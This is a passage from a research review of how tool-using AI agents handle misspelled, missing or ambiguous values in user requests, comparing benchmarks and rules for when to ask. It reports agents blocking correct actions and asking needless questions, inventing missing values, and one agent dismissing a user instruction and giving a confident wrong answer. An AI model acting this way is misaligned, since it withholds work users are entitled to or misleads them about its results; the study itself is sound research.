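where τ is the minimum score and δ the minimum lead. Otherwise the agent asks a question, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

In the "Jhon" example, John scored 0.88 and Jon 0.12. With a minimum score of 0.8 and a minimum lead of 0.5, the agent would write to John. With a minimum score of 0.9, it would ask the user. The paper describes the rule in terms of scores and thresholds, but in the experiment the researchers implemented it by prompting the models to compare candidates, without properly calibrated scores.

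The confidence check also blocked many correct actions. Each method had 300 runs, and the published percentages imply that acting directly produced 222 correct actions and 78 wrong ones. With the check, there were no wrong actions but only 95 correct ones, so the user lost about 1.6 correctly completed tasks for each mistake avoided.

Some of that caution was justified. Five of the 60 tasks had no single right answer, such as a request to delete "the old launch plan" when several existed, so the agent should ask. But those tasks account for only 25 of the 205 runs in which the confidence check made the agent hold back. Suresh Babu and Indukuri report no unnecessary questions, but they count a question as unnecessary only if the task had just one plausible candidate. At least 75 of the 205 runs seem to have involved similar documents, accounts or records, where acting directly never led to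 a mistake. An agent that stopped this often would annoy most users, and a less cautious check might have prevented most of the errors with fewer interruptions.

The 26% is also a poor estimate of how often agents act on the wrong record in practice, because the researchers built the tasks to contain confusable records. Eight calendar tasks account for 40 of the 78 wrong actions, and the five tasks without a right answer account for another 25. The methods that act directly could hardly succeed on those five, because they had to choose a record without asking. Where people or objects merely had similar names, the agents chose wrongly in 20% of runs.

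All the tests concern ambiguous references, and none of the requests was misspelled. The check would probably help with "Jhon" if the search for candidates tolerates spelling errors and returns both John and Jon. It would do little for a customer who mistypes an order number. The lookup returns only one order, which matches the typed number exactly, so the agent has good reason to be confident. To catch the error, the agent would have to notice that the order is for a lamp when the customer asked to cancel a chair.

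## Do agents ask about a doubtful value, or guess it?

Agents usually guess. In tests since 2024, most agents asked about missing values less often than they should have. They asked about wrong values even less often in the benchmark that compares the two most directly. Agents also ask needless questions, many about details the user has already given. Nearly all of this evidence comes from requests that leave something out, so it shows little about how agents handle a typo in a name or number.

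Wang and colleagues based the benchmark NoisyToolBench on the faults they had found in their volunteers' requests: missing information (the most common), wrong information, references that could mean more than one thing, and tasks the tools could not do.

### A benchmark of 200 faulty requests

The team took 200 requests without faults from ToolBench and rewrote them by hand to introduce these faults. They intended the mix of faults to reflect what the volunteers wrote. However, all the published accuracies are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the benchmark has 50 requests for each kind of fault.

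Each item includes the question the agent should ask, the user's answer and the expected tool calls. A program plays the user. If the agent's question is close enough in meaning to the expected one, the program gives the prepared answer. Otherwise it replies that it can't provide any more information. The benchmark has five measures:

- whether the agent asks the expected question at any point
- whether it makes all the expected calls with the right arguments
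- whether its final answer does what the user wanted, using data from the tools
- how many irrelevant or repeated questions it asks
- how many steps it takes, counting replies, questions and tool calls

GPT-4o judges the calls and the final answer. When people checked 50 cases, they agreed with the automatic scores 90% of the time.

The researchers also wrote a prompt, Ask-when-Needed, which adds a step before each tool call. The model reads the request and the tool's documentation and decides whether it has what it needs. It asks the user to supply any missing detail and to correct any that looks wrong. If no tool can do the job, it tells the user.

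The table shows how often eight models asked the expected question, first with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and then with Ask-when-Needed (AwN). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Missing value, ordinary | Missing value, AwN | Several referents, ordinary | Several referents, AwN | Wrong value, ordinary | Wrong value, AwN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 74 | 20 | 86 | 50 | 74 |
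| GPT-4 Turbo | 74 | 94 | 72 | 76 | 52 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 90 | 18 | 80 | 12 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44 | 70 | 24 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22 | 86 | 22 | 74 | 8 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24 | 54 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 34 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 78 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 80 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Average | 38 | 78 | 21 | 69 | 18 | 53 |

With either prompt, every model asked about missing values at least as often as about wrong ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The difference between missing and wrong values is more likely to have lasted, because it has a cause outside the models.

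The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, asked almost no questions until the prompt told them to. Even so, o3-mini made the correct tool calls for 16% of the requests with missing values. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its reasoning ability, though some of those calls may have been lucky guesses.

Asking the right question often didn't lead to the right calls. With Ask-when-Needed, GPT-4o asked the expected question for 90% of the requests with missing values but made the right calls for only 58%. For requests with wrong values, it asked the expected question for 60% and made the right calls for 44%. Some of these tasks were hard in themselves, since GPT-4o reached the right final answer for only 54% of a separate set of 200 clear requests.

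Four models tried those clear requests with both prompts, and Ask-when-Needed changed their success rates by no more than 4 percentage points. The paper doesn't report how many needless questions the agents asked on these requests. On the requests with wrong values, the models in the table averaged between 0.04 and 0.76 irrelevant or repeated questions per request. Gemini 1.5 averaged about nine such questions per request when there were several referents and it used a method that explores several possible sequences of calls.

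### Why a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one

A schema lists the required parameters, so an ordinary program can tell when one is empty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses this in *HammerBench*, a benchmark for phone assistants. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One learned to decide for itself when to ask the user a question. The other wrote a draft tool call at every turn, however incomplete, and a program compared the draft with the schema to find missing values and determine what to ask. In 100 conversations that people assessed, the first version completed 68% of the tasks and the second completed 84%.

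That check doesn't catch a wrong value, because the field is filled in. A program can still catch a value that breaks a stated format, such as a date with a thirteenth month, and a mistyped password makes the login fail. A message to a mistyped e-mail address may bounce a few minutes later, after the agent has already reported it as sent. If the address belongs to somebody else, the message goes to that person without an error.

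The same blind spot appears in the mathematics of a more elaborate method. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, built an agent called SAGE-Agent that calculates how certain it is of a possible tool call. It gives each argument a certainty and multiplies them:

certainty of the call = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ.

A filled argument has a certainty of 1. An empty argument with *k* possible values has a certainty of 1/*k*, and one with unlimited possible values, such as a free-text message, has a certainty close to zero.

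SAGE-Agent scores each possible question by how much it expects the answer to raise the certainty of its tool call, minus a penalty for arguments it has already asked about. It asks the user the best-scoring question unless the expected gain is too small. For example, if a user books a flight without saying which of three cabin classes they want, the certainty of the call is 1/3. Asking about the class would raise it to 1, so the question scores 2/3 before any penalty.

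Suppose a user asks for a bank transfer but mistypes the account number. Both the amount and the account number have values, so the certainty is 1 × 1 = 1, and the agent makes the transfer. It would ask only if the language model had marked the account number as unknown, or if the transfer failed. To account for typos, the method would need an estimate of how often users mistype account numbers.

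### What later benchmarks count as a doubtful value

Several other benchmarks test whether agents ask. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) and *ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) include requests that an agent should question instead of carrying out. Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench to test SAGE-Agent against other methods. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) adapts two older tests, WebShop (online shopping) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The table shows how each team made its doubtful requests and whether any contain a misspelled value that still looks valid.

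| Benchmark | Source of the doubt | Misspelled but plausible values |
|---|---|---|
| NoisyToolBench | People rewrote clear requests, in some cases to include wrong details | Possibly some, but no count |
| When2Call | A model rewrote requests to leave out one required value | None intended |
| ACEBench | Requests omit a required value or break a stated format | None intended; a filter removes spelling errors |
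| HammerBench | A model wrote requests containing only the most commonly used values | None intended |
| ClarifyBench | A model left out up to three values, or wrote requests that cause a tool error | None described |
| WebShop and ALFWorld variants | The researchers deleted details from half the tasks | None intended |

A seventh test, AskBench, separates missing information from false premises. It is used in *CLEAT* (2026), a method for teaching agents when to ask. A false premise is closer to a typo than an omission is, but it may contradict something the model has learned, which a wrong account number does not.

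When2Call has 3,652 questions, 1,062 of which lack a required value. For each question, the model chooses between calling a tool, asking for more information, saying it can't help and answering directly. The best of the widely used open models chose correctly 51% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64% on a smaller version in which it wrote its own responses. Ross and colleagues found that the Qwen and xLAM models asked about a missing value more than half the time, but often made one up. The same models also asked when no answer could have helped, because they tended not to say that no available tool fitted the request.

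Training a model to ask or decline can easily go too far. Adding examples of both to the training of a model with 4 billion parameters raised its score on When2Call from 48% to 68%, but its accuracy on ordinary tool calls fell from 58% to 52% because it had become too reluctant to make them.

ACEBench comes closest to testing how agents handle wrong values. It has 50 requests with a missing value and 50 with a malformed one, according to EvalScope, a framework for running benchmarks. In one example, a user asks about a tennis team called "Team@1234", but the schema allows only letters and spaces. A model passes if it points out the faulty value. GPT-4o scored 93% on a category that combines these requests with requests the tools can't fulfil. Some small models did far worse. Qwen2.5-7B caught 26% of the missing values and 36% of the malformed ones, and Watt-Tool-8B, a model specialised for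 tool use, caught 7% and 1%.

A team name such as "Manchster United" would satisfy the same rule, so a model could get a perfect score on ACEBench without questioning an ordinary misspelling. One of the paper's sample requests may itself contain an accidental misspelling. It gives a football team's name as "footbaoo$156", while the expected answer gives the faulty value as "football$156".

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) reused ACEBench but excluded it from its main experiments because the benchmark was too small and too sensitive to wording. Agreement between the original and reworded versions was only 0.56, below the required 0.80. The rewording may have caused part of this gap by also weakening the instructions about how to format the answer.

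HammerBench has 3,240 requests with missing values. They are short because real requests are short, with 76% of those in the phone logs having fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The conversations follow a fixed script, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would choose to ask. But it does count drafts that contain parameters they shouldn't. In the first turn, before the user had supplied everything, 9% of GPT-4o's drafts and 53% of those by the small Ministral-8B contained such parameters. By the last turn, the rates had fallen to 7% and 18%. This suggests that gaps lead models to invent things, as does the deletion experiment by Xiong and colleagues, in which models mostly put something else in place of a deleted value.

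### Needless questions

ClarifyBench gives the clearest count of needless questions, because about a third of its requests already contain everything the agent needs. The paper reports 716 requests in total, but its counts by type add up to only 652. The table shows the average number of questions per task for five methods, all using GPT-4o.

| Method | Values missing or unclear | Nothing missing | Request would cause an error |
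|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that can ask questions | 2.68 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| Prompted to anticipate ambiguities (ProCoT) | 2.07 | 2.14 | 2.43 |
| Compares possible interpretations (Active Task Disambiguation) | 3.42 | 2.94 | 2.63 |
| Ordinary agent with extra details of the schemas | 2.56 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| SAGE-Agent | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.26 |

The ordinary agent asked nearly as many questions about complete requests as about incomplete ones, and ProCoT asked slightly more. Some of these questions may have been useful, because the simulated user also makes an average of 2.4 follow-up requests per task, and some of those may have been unclear.

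SAGE-Agent asked about half as many questions as the ordinary agent, yet it got 60% of the tool calls entirely right on the unclear requests, compared with 43% for the ordinary agent. When Suri and colleagues turned on the penalty for asking about the same argument again, SAGE-Agent asked 18% to 27% fewer questions with little change in accuracy. Many of the questions it asked without the penalty were therefore redundant.

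Agents may ask more questions in tests than in real use, because some test prompts invite questions. In one experiment, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) warns the agent that its task "may be missing critical information" and tells it to ask for any missing details, which users don't usually do.

Scoring rules also differ on whether an agent has to ask. The judge in *UniACE* (2026), a framework that combines several benchmarks, passes an agent that correctly infers a missing value from context and fails one that invents it. This rule is sensible for omissions, but it would also pass an agent that copied a mistyped account number from the user's message.

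### How often recent agents ask

More recent models still rarely ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. The users leave out some of what they want, most often in tasks that involve finding information. In those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5% of cases.

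Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked in total were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with the task's requirements.

Asking did not reliably help. When the researchers compared attempts at the same task, four models did better when they asked a question and five did worse. This was partly due to the simulated user's answers, 78% of which added details that were not in the task and 9% of which contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

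An agent can also succeed without knowing what the user meant. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. Four models each attempted its 28 tasks with unclear requests once, and chose the right item in 78 of the 112 attempts. The researchers read the records of these successes to see what each agent knew when it chose. In three cases the user had answered a question, in three others the evidence was enough without one, and three more could not be classified. In the remaining 69, at least two items still fitted the request, so the right choice was a lucky guess. A test that checked only the final state would have scored all 78 the same.

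### Weighing the cost of a question against the cost of a mistake

A simple rule for when to ask compares two costs. Let *p* be the probability that the value is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong value, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

The break-even probability is therefore *c*/*L*. The amounts in the following examples are invented. Suppose answering a question takes 15 seconds of the user's time, worth 10 cents.

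A wrong weather report costs the user perhaps 30 cents' worth of time to notice the mistake and try again. If asking costs 10 cents, the agent should ask only when the chance of a mistake is above 10/30, or about 33%. With "Colubmia, MO", the chance that the user meant somewhere other than Columbia is probably below 1%. That puts the expected loss from going ahead below 0.3 cents, so the agent should look up the weather without asking.

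Sending $2,000 to the wrong account costs $1,000 on average if the bank can typically recover half of the money. Even if users mistype only one account number in a thousand, the expected loss is $1, ten times the cost of asking. The agent should confirm the number unless the chance of a mistake is below one in 10,000.

An e-mail to "Jhon" falls between the two. In the earlier example with a John and a Jon, the chance of choosing the wrong person was 12%. At that probability, asking is worthwhile if a misdirected message would cost more than 10/0.12 = 83 cents, as almost any private message would.

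In the bank transfer case, a mistyped account number looks just like a correct one. The agent can't tell which transfers are risky, so it has to use the same average probability for all of them. Under the rule, it must then confirm either every transfer of this size or none. With these numbers, confirming a thousand transfers would take $100 worth of users' time and prevent one $1,000 mistake.

The rule also assumes that the user's answer settles the matter. That is often untrue. If *q* is the probability that the value is still wrong after the user has answered, the condition becomes

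(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

In the voice tests by Ray and Barres, agents that checked a wrong value with the caller ended up with the right one only 24% to 37% of the time. At 24%, confirming the transfer would save an average of 24 cents, which is still more than the question costs. But a user who copied the number from the wrong invoice will look at that invoice again and confirm the number, so "Is 4417059288 correct?" is a weak check. Showing the account owner's name is better because the user can compare it with the person they meant to pay.

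Asking the user doesn't solve every problem. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) studied airline and shop agents whose users make ambiguous or unsupported requests. The agents file an internal report when they can't resolve an ambiguity, and pass unsupported requests to human staff. The study covers user errors such as unclear pronouns and contradictory instructions, but not misspelled values.

Looking something up is often cheaper than asking. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, let an agent choose between asking the user, searching for information, making a change it can undo and making one it can't. Each option has a value:

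value = P(success) − λ × cost − η × P(critical error),

where λ and η set how heavily costs and critical errors count. If the bank's software can show who owns the account, a search costs almost nothing, and the agent needs to ask only when the name doesn't match.

Liu and colleagues count an error as critical only when the agent takes an irreversible step without the required authorisation. If a customer mistypes an account number and authorises the payment, the task fails, but the error probably doesn't count as critical. A bank would want to penalise that mistake more heavily than a failed weather lookup.

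The researchers also tested what follows each choice. They saved 1,036 points in an agent's work, tried every available option at each one and let the agent continue from there. Starting with a question didn't prevent every later mistake. Critical errors occurred in 4.3% of the runs that began with a question and 3.7% of those that began with an irreversible action, though the comparison is loose because irreversible actions were available at only about a fifth of the points.

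### The case for silent repair

Agents don't need to ask about most typos in ordinary words. In the typo benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, the 21 models made the right call for an average of 59% of the misspelled requests without being able to ask. An agent that asked about every typo would have interrupted those users unnecessarily. In the weather example, even a one-in-ten chance of a mistake would not justify asking.

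If about half of an agent's questions concern things the user has already said, as in PersonaCUABench, a rule to ask more will mostly produce more such questions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), for example, agents turn a written brief for a mechanical part into a design problem that software can solve. Allowing the main model to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

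The researchers then let the agent ask only about details it had labelled as assumptions. This stopped the needless questions but also some useful ones, and the agent lost three correct results. It had labelled the relevant details as assumptions but hadn't asked about them.

Stricter checks have a price too, as Suresh Babu and Indukuri found when theirs prevented every wrong-entity action but also blocked many correct ones.

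An agent can also act first and let the user object. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt telling the agent that users will correct an answer that isn't what they wanted, so it can answer before using up all its questions. This works well for a weather report or a search, where the user can see the mistake and the agent hasn't changed anything.

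There is much less evidence that questions annoy people. Most of these studies use simulated users, which have unlimited patience. The small user study by Wang and colleagues suggests the opposite, since five volunteers rated the agent's questions 4.2 out of 5 on average for relevance and helpfulness. But the volunteers saw questions about only ten tools, and they did not rate what it is like to answer questions all day.

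### The case for asking

Silently correcting a value is much riskier than silently correcting an ordinary word, because the user can't tell a good correction from a bad one. Correcting can also cause errors, as Ye and colleagues found with slightly misspelled tool names.

Agents in EgoUseBench succeeded in 70% of the attempts, but mostly by guessing which item the user wanted, so a good success rate is not much reassurance. Guessing might be acceptable for a shopping list but not for a payment, and a run of correct guesses gives the user no warning that the next one may be wrong.

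Asking also corrects mistakes that the agent could not have corrected on its own. In the engineering study, questions corrected six misreadings, five of which came from briefs with a gap that would have changed the design. Among NoisyToolBench requests with wrong values, the Ask-when-Needed prompt raised the average share that ended in the right tool calls from 16% to 37%.

The arguments for asking and for guessing mostly concern different kinds of error, so an agent doesn't need a single policy. It can correct typos in ordinary words without comment. When it corrects a value and the action is easy to undo, it can act and mention the change, for example by starting its reply with "In Columbia, Missouri". The user can then object, and reading the correction takes less effort than answering a question. Before an action that is hard to undo, the agent should look up whatever it can and confirm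 the rest with the user, even if nothing looks wrong.

Agents respond to instructions to confirm. In PersonaCUABench, agents asked the user something in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review an action first, mostly to get approval, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to act. But they asked nothing in 22% of the cases where the user wanted a review, so for payments and deletions, developers would do better to have the software block the call until the user approves it.

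## Does noise do more damage over many turns and steps?

Noise can do more damage over many turns and steps, mainly when nothing later in the task exposes the error. A vague request often becomes clearer as a conversation goes on, because the agent asks about it or the user adds details. But a wrong value that looks valid can pass from one tool call to the next without causing an error message. None of the larger studies tests the same noise in short and long versions of a task, so the evidence on length itself is indirect. Most of them also test vague or contradictory users rather than users who misspell things.

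### How an error fades or spreads

Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp but mistypes one digit of the order number, and the agent opens somebody else's order for a chair. The agent could notice the mismatch and ask the customer about it. If it doesn't, its next three calls may also go wrong, sending a courier to the other customer's address, refunding that customer's card and e-mailing them the confirmation.

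Let *k* be the number of chances the agent gets to notice the error before it does something it can't undo, and let *r* be the probability that it notices each time. Then:

P(error survives) = (1 − *r*)ᵏ.

If an agent has three chances to notice an error and a 30% probability of noticing it each time, about a third of errors go unnoticed (0.7³ = 0.34). For "Columbia, MD", *r* is close to zero, so extra steps hardly help. The formula treats the chances as independent, which probably overstates how many errors get caught, because an agent that has accepted an order number once has little reason to doubt it later.

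Noise can also make every step slightly less reliable, for instance when the user types carelessly throughout. If a task takes six calls and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes about 89% of tasks (0.98⁶). If noise lowers that per-call rate to 96%, the agent completes only 78%, so a two-point drop per call reduces task completion by about ten points.

### Five kinds of difficult customer

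*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to two tests in which an agent talks to a simulated customer over several turns: τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and VitaBench, which covers services such as deliveries. It uses five kinds of user noise and five kinds of tool noise, based on common problems in logs of real interactions. The tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete results and false data.

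Their examples of user noise all start from a passenger who asks exactly how many suitcases they can bring with their reservation:

- **Ambiguity:** the passenger no longer mentions the reservation.
- **Contradiction:** they add that the limit may be one suitcase or three.
- **Redundancy:** they ask the same question twice.
- **Topic drift:** they also ask about meals and aisle seats.
- **Boundary probing:** they ask whether the airline would accept one suitcase too many.

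None of these is a typo, and the paper mentions typos only as something future work could add. The "contradiction" is also mild, since the passenger says they aren't sure and asks the agent to confirm the number.

A language model wrote the noise, following a prompt that the researchers had tuned to do as much damage as possible. In their notation, the best prompt is

θ* = arg max *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to *G*(*x*; θ) being solvable.

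Here *x* is the original message, *G* is the model that rewrites it, θ is that model's prompt, and *L* is how much worse a reference agent *A* does on the rewritten message. The reference agent is OpenAI's o3. Without the constraint, the most damaging rewrite would be one that makes the task impossible. Once the researchers had the prompt, they used it unchanged for every agent.

The paper also defines a strict form of success, in which a run succeeds only if every step is consistent with the task and the final result is correct. An agent that takes one inconsistent step therefore fails even if it reaches the right outcome. However, the paper describes its main scores only as average success over four attempts, so it isn't clear that the strict rule applies to them.

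The study reports testing 24 models, some both with and without reasoning. The averages below are for the 25 configurations in the printed results.

| Test and model | No noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| τ²-bench, average | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| VitaBench, GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| VitaBench, o3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
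| VitaBench, average | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

On τ²-bench, tool noise did three times as much damage as user noise, and the researchers conclude that agents are significantly more sensitive to tool noise. On VitaBench, the difference nearly disappeared, and user noise did at least as much damage as tool noise in 11 of the 25 configurations.

User noise and tool noise also can't be measured on a common scale. A booking system that returns nothing is a much bigger obstacle than a passenger who asks about meals, and a different choice of examples could have reversed the ranking. On τ²-bench, o3 lost only 2 points to user noise, less than almost any other model, even though the researchers had tuned the noise against it, so the tuning may not have made the user noise much harder.

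### Did contradictions do the most damage?

Wang and colleagues report that contradictions hurt most on the user's side and ambiguity caused only limited losses. Their detailed results only partly support this. The table shows the average change in success, in percentage points, across 17 configurations.

| User noise | Retail | In-store services | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | −18.2 | −15.8 | −2.9 |
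| Contradiction | −14.2 | −17.7 | +1.5 |
| Topic drift | −10.0 | −6.2 | +4.6 |
| Redundancy | −8.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| Boundary probing | −6.1 | −4.4 | +6.1 |

In retail, ambiguity was the most damaging kind of user noise for all 17 models. For in-store services, contradictions did slightly more damage than ambiguity. In the delivery tasks, four of the five kinds seem to have helped, probably because the baseline is unreliable. For example, Qwen3-Max's delivery score without noise is 27.0% in the user-noise results but 47.5% in the tool-noise results.

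The table leaves out the airline tasks because their printed results look like a copying error. For 15 of 16 configurations, the score with an ambiguous user is identical to the score with misleading tool output, and for the other the two scores differ by 0.1. The scores for boundary probing all match the scores without noise. Ambiguity and contradiction both did substantial harm in two of the three remaining areas, but the data don't clearly show which did more.

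Most models also lost more accuracy when the researchers added noise in the middle of a task than when they added it early or late. The researchers suggest that agents are still cautious at the start and have few choices left near the end, while in the middle they act on what they have collected and treat the noise as fact. An early error has the most time to spread, but the agent also has the most time to correct it, so this result fits a mixture of the two effects.

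### Do models repair the noise, or does the simulated user?

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between user noise and tool noise to what models already know. In their view, a model can use its general knowledge to work out what a badly worded request means, but it has no other source for the facts a failed tool would have provided.

This explanation would fit typos in ordinary words better than the noise they tested. An agent can't work out from general knowledge which reservation a passenger means. If the first message leaves that out, the agent has to get it from the user or a lookup.

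In these tests, the simulated customer can always supply the missing information, because it works from a script that contains the correct facts. Noise changes the wording of a message but not the goal of the task. In τ³-bench, a later version of the test, the simulated customer's prompt includes instructions to follow the script and disclose information gradually as the agent asks for it. An airline agent usually has to ask for a reservation number anyway, and once the customer answers, the vagueness of the first message no longer matters, even though the agent hasn't repaired it.

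The paper's introduction gives a similar explanation, that the simulated user varies and is hard to control. The VitaBench results also count against a general ability to repair user noise, because such an ability should have produced a clear gap there too.

In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for behavior by simulated customers that makes agents fail. One language model reads conversations in which an agent succeeded and rewrites the customer's persona to make the next ones harder. Other models reject personas that make the task impossible, and the researchers test the best remaining persona on new tasks. Success rates fell for all seven agents in all four areas they compared, by a median of 22.9 percentage points.

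In telecom support, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and customer, the agent succeeded in 81.5% of attempts with the standard customer and 56.2% with the persona from the search, a loss of 25.3 points. The loss shrank to 4.3 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the customer and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did, each compared with the same model playing the standard customer. Some shrinkage was likely because the search had adapted the persona to how GPT-5.4 played it. Even so, changing only the model that plays the customer could reduce the loss a benchmark measures to about a fifth, even with the same persona instructions.

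Standard simulated customers also behave differently from real ones. On an index that compares them with human users, the standard airline customer scored 67.5 and the evolved one 73.1, while humans scored 90.7. If real customers give information less readily than simulated ones, noise in the first message will take longer to clear up than it does in these benchmarks.

### Long tasks with one thing changed

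*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 50 longer tasks. Of these, 25 came from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 came from Toolathlon, which involves working across everyday software.

Each perturbation changed one of four things: the user's message, the written procedure for the task, the earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. It either removed information, added irrelevant information, or made something incorrect. That gives 12 combinations, and each model attempted 300 perturbed tasks per benchmark.

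A separate language model checked that each perturbation changed only one thing, kept the goal the same and still allowed the agent to reach the right answer. When the missing information was necessary, the researchers added a simulated user who supplied it only if the agent asked.

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Relative loss (%) | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed | Relative loss (%) |
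|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1 |
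| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4 |

Scores fell by a larger percentage on Toolathlon than on APEX-Agents, but by less than half as many percentage points (6.6 against 15.3). The clean scores are unreliable because they come from a single attempt at each task. GLM-5.2's 56% loss on Toolathlon is measured against a clean score of only four completed tasks, so one more or one fewer would have changed it considerably.

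Across all ten models, the link between general capability and robustness was weak and could be due to chance. The three models with the highest capability scores lost less than half as much as the others on average. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have nearly the same capability score, and one lost 4% on APEX-Agents while the other lost 47%.

Only three of the 12 combinations touch the user's message, so the averages mostly reflect other problems. Xu and colleagues compared the combinations for five of the models. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than anything else. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedure and irrelevant additions did the most damage.

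The Toolathlon result makes sense if agents seldom ask questions, as other studies have found, because any agent could have gotten the missing detail by asking for it.

The "incorrect" user messages are the closest thing to a typo test in these long-task studies. The model that wrote them could add a recognisable typo or a homophone, write a tool's name in the wrong style, have the user correct themselves mid-sentence, or spell a few words by sound. Names, numbers and dates could be misspelled but couldn't become different values, though one of the paper's examples breaks this rule by changing a software branch from "main" to "release". On Toolathlon, these messages did far less damage than messages with something missing. Because they mix typos with other changes, the result doesn't show how much damage the typos did on their own.

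### A missing number that reached the final answer

One of the APEX-Agents failures shows how an early gap can turn into a confident wrong answer. The task is to calculate how much value an acquisition adds when a company buys a business at a lower multiple of its earnings than the stock market gives the buyer. The formula is

(*X* − *Y*) × *Z*,

where *X* is the buyer's multiple, *Y* is the multiple it pays and *Z* is the target's earnings. With the task's figures, the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars.

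The researchers deleted the 17.1 from notes in the earlier conversation. The agent could still have found it in a slide deck, where it appeared twice, or asked the user for it. The agent did open the deck, but looked only for the earnings figure. It then calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097 million dollars, which is the price of the acquisition rather than the value it adds. The user had also told the agent to keep the buyer's multiples constant, which clearly implied that the calculation needed them, but the agent dismissed that instruction as irrelevant.

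The team read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding at the original. In 27, the agent never remarked that a value or an answer might be wrong. In two it briefly expressed doubt, and in one it stated a problem clearly, then gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The agent never suggested in any run that someone had altered its instructions or data. In 13 of the 30 runs, its first visible mistake was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later steps.

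This is good evidence that errors can spread unnoticed, but it doesn't show how often they do. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out any run where the agent noticed the problem and recovered. It comes from one model and 13 tasks, and some of the 30 runs might have failed on a second attempt at the original task anyway. On APEX-Agents, the model's average score fell by 41 points, equivalent to 123 of the 300 runs going from full marks to zero. The audit covers only ten runs from that benchmark, so it doesn't account for most of the loss.

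Agents that recover from noise may use more tokens to do so. When Hunyuan-3-High completed a perturbed task, it used 73% more tokens on average than when it completed an original one, and it achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens overall. Median token use barely changed, so most successful runs used about as many tokens as before and a few used far more. In one run, an agent with misleading notes about its tools tried one argument format after another and didn't make a working call until step 6, compared with step 2 in the original task. The notes included an instruction to check the tool's actual schema.

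Subtle changes to the tools did more damage than obvious ones. Hunyuan-3-High's success fell by 21 points when a tool had a false description, but by only about 5 points when a tool was missing or a fake one was added. These numbers are small, with roughly four tasks out of 19 lost to false descriptions and one lost in each of the other groups. But the likely reason, which also applies to value errors, is that a falsely described tool still runs, while a missing one causes an error message.

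### Requests for options that don't exist

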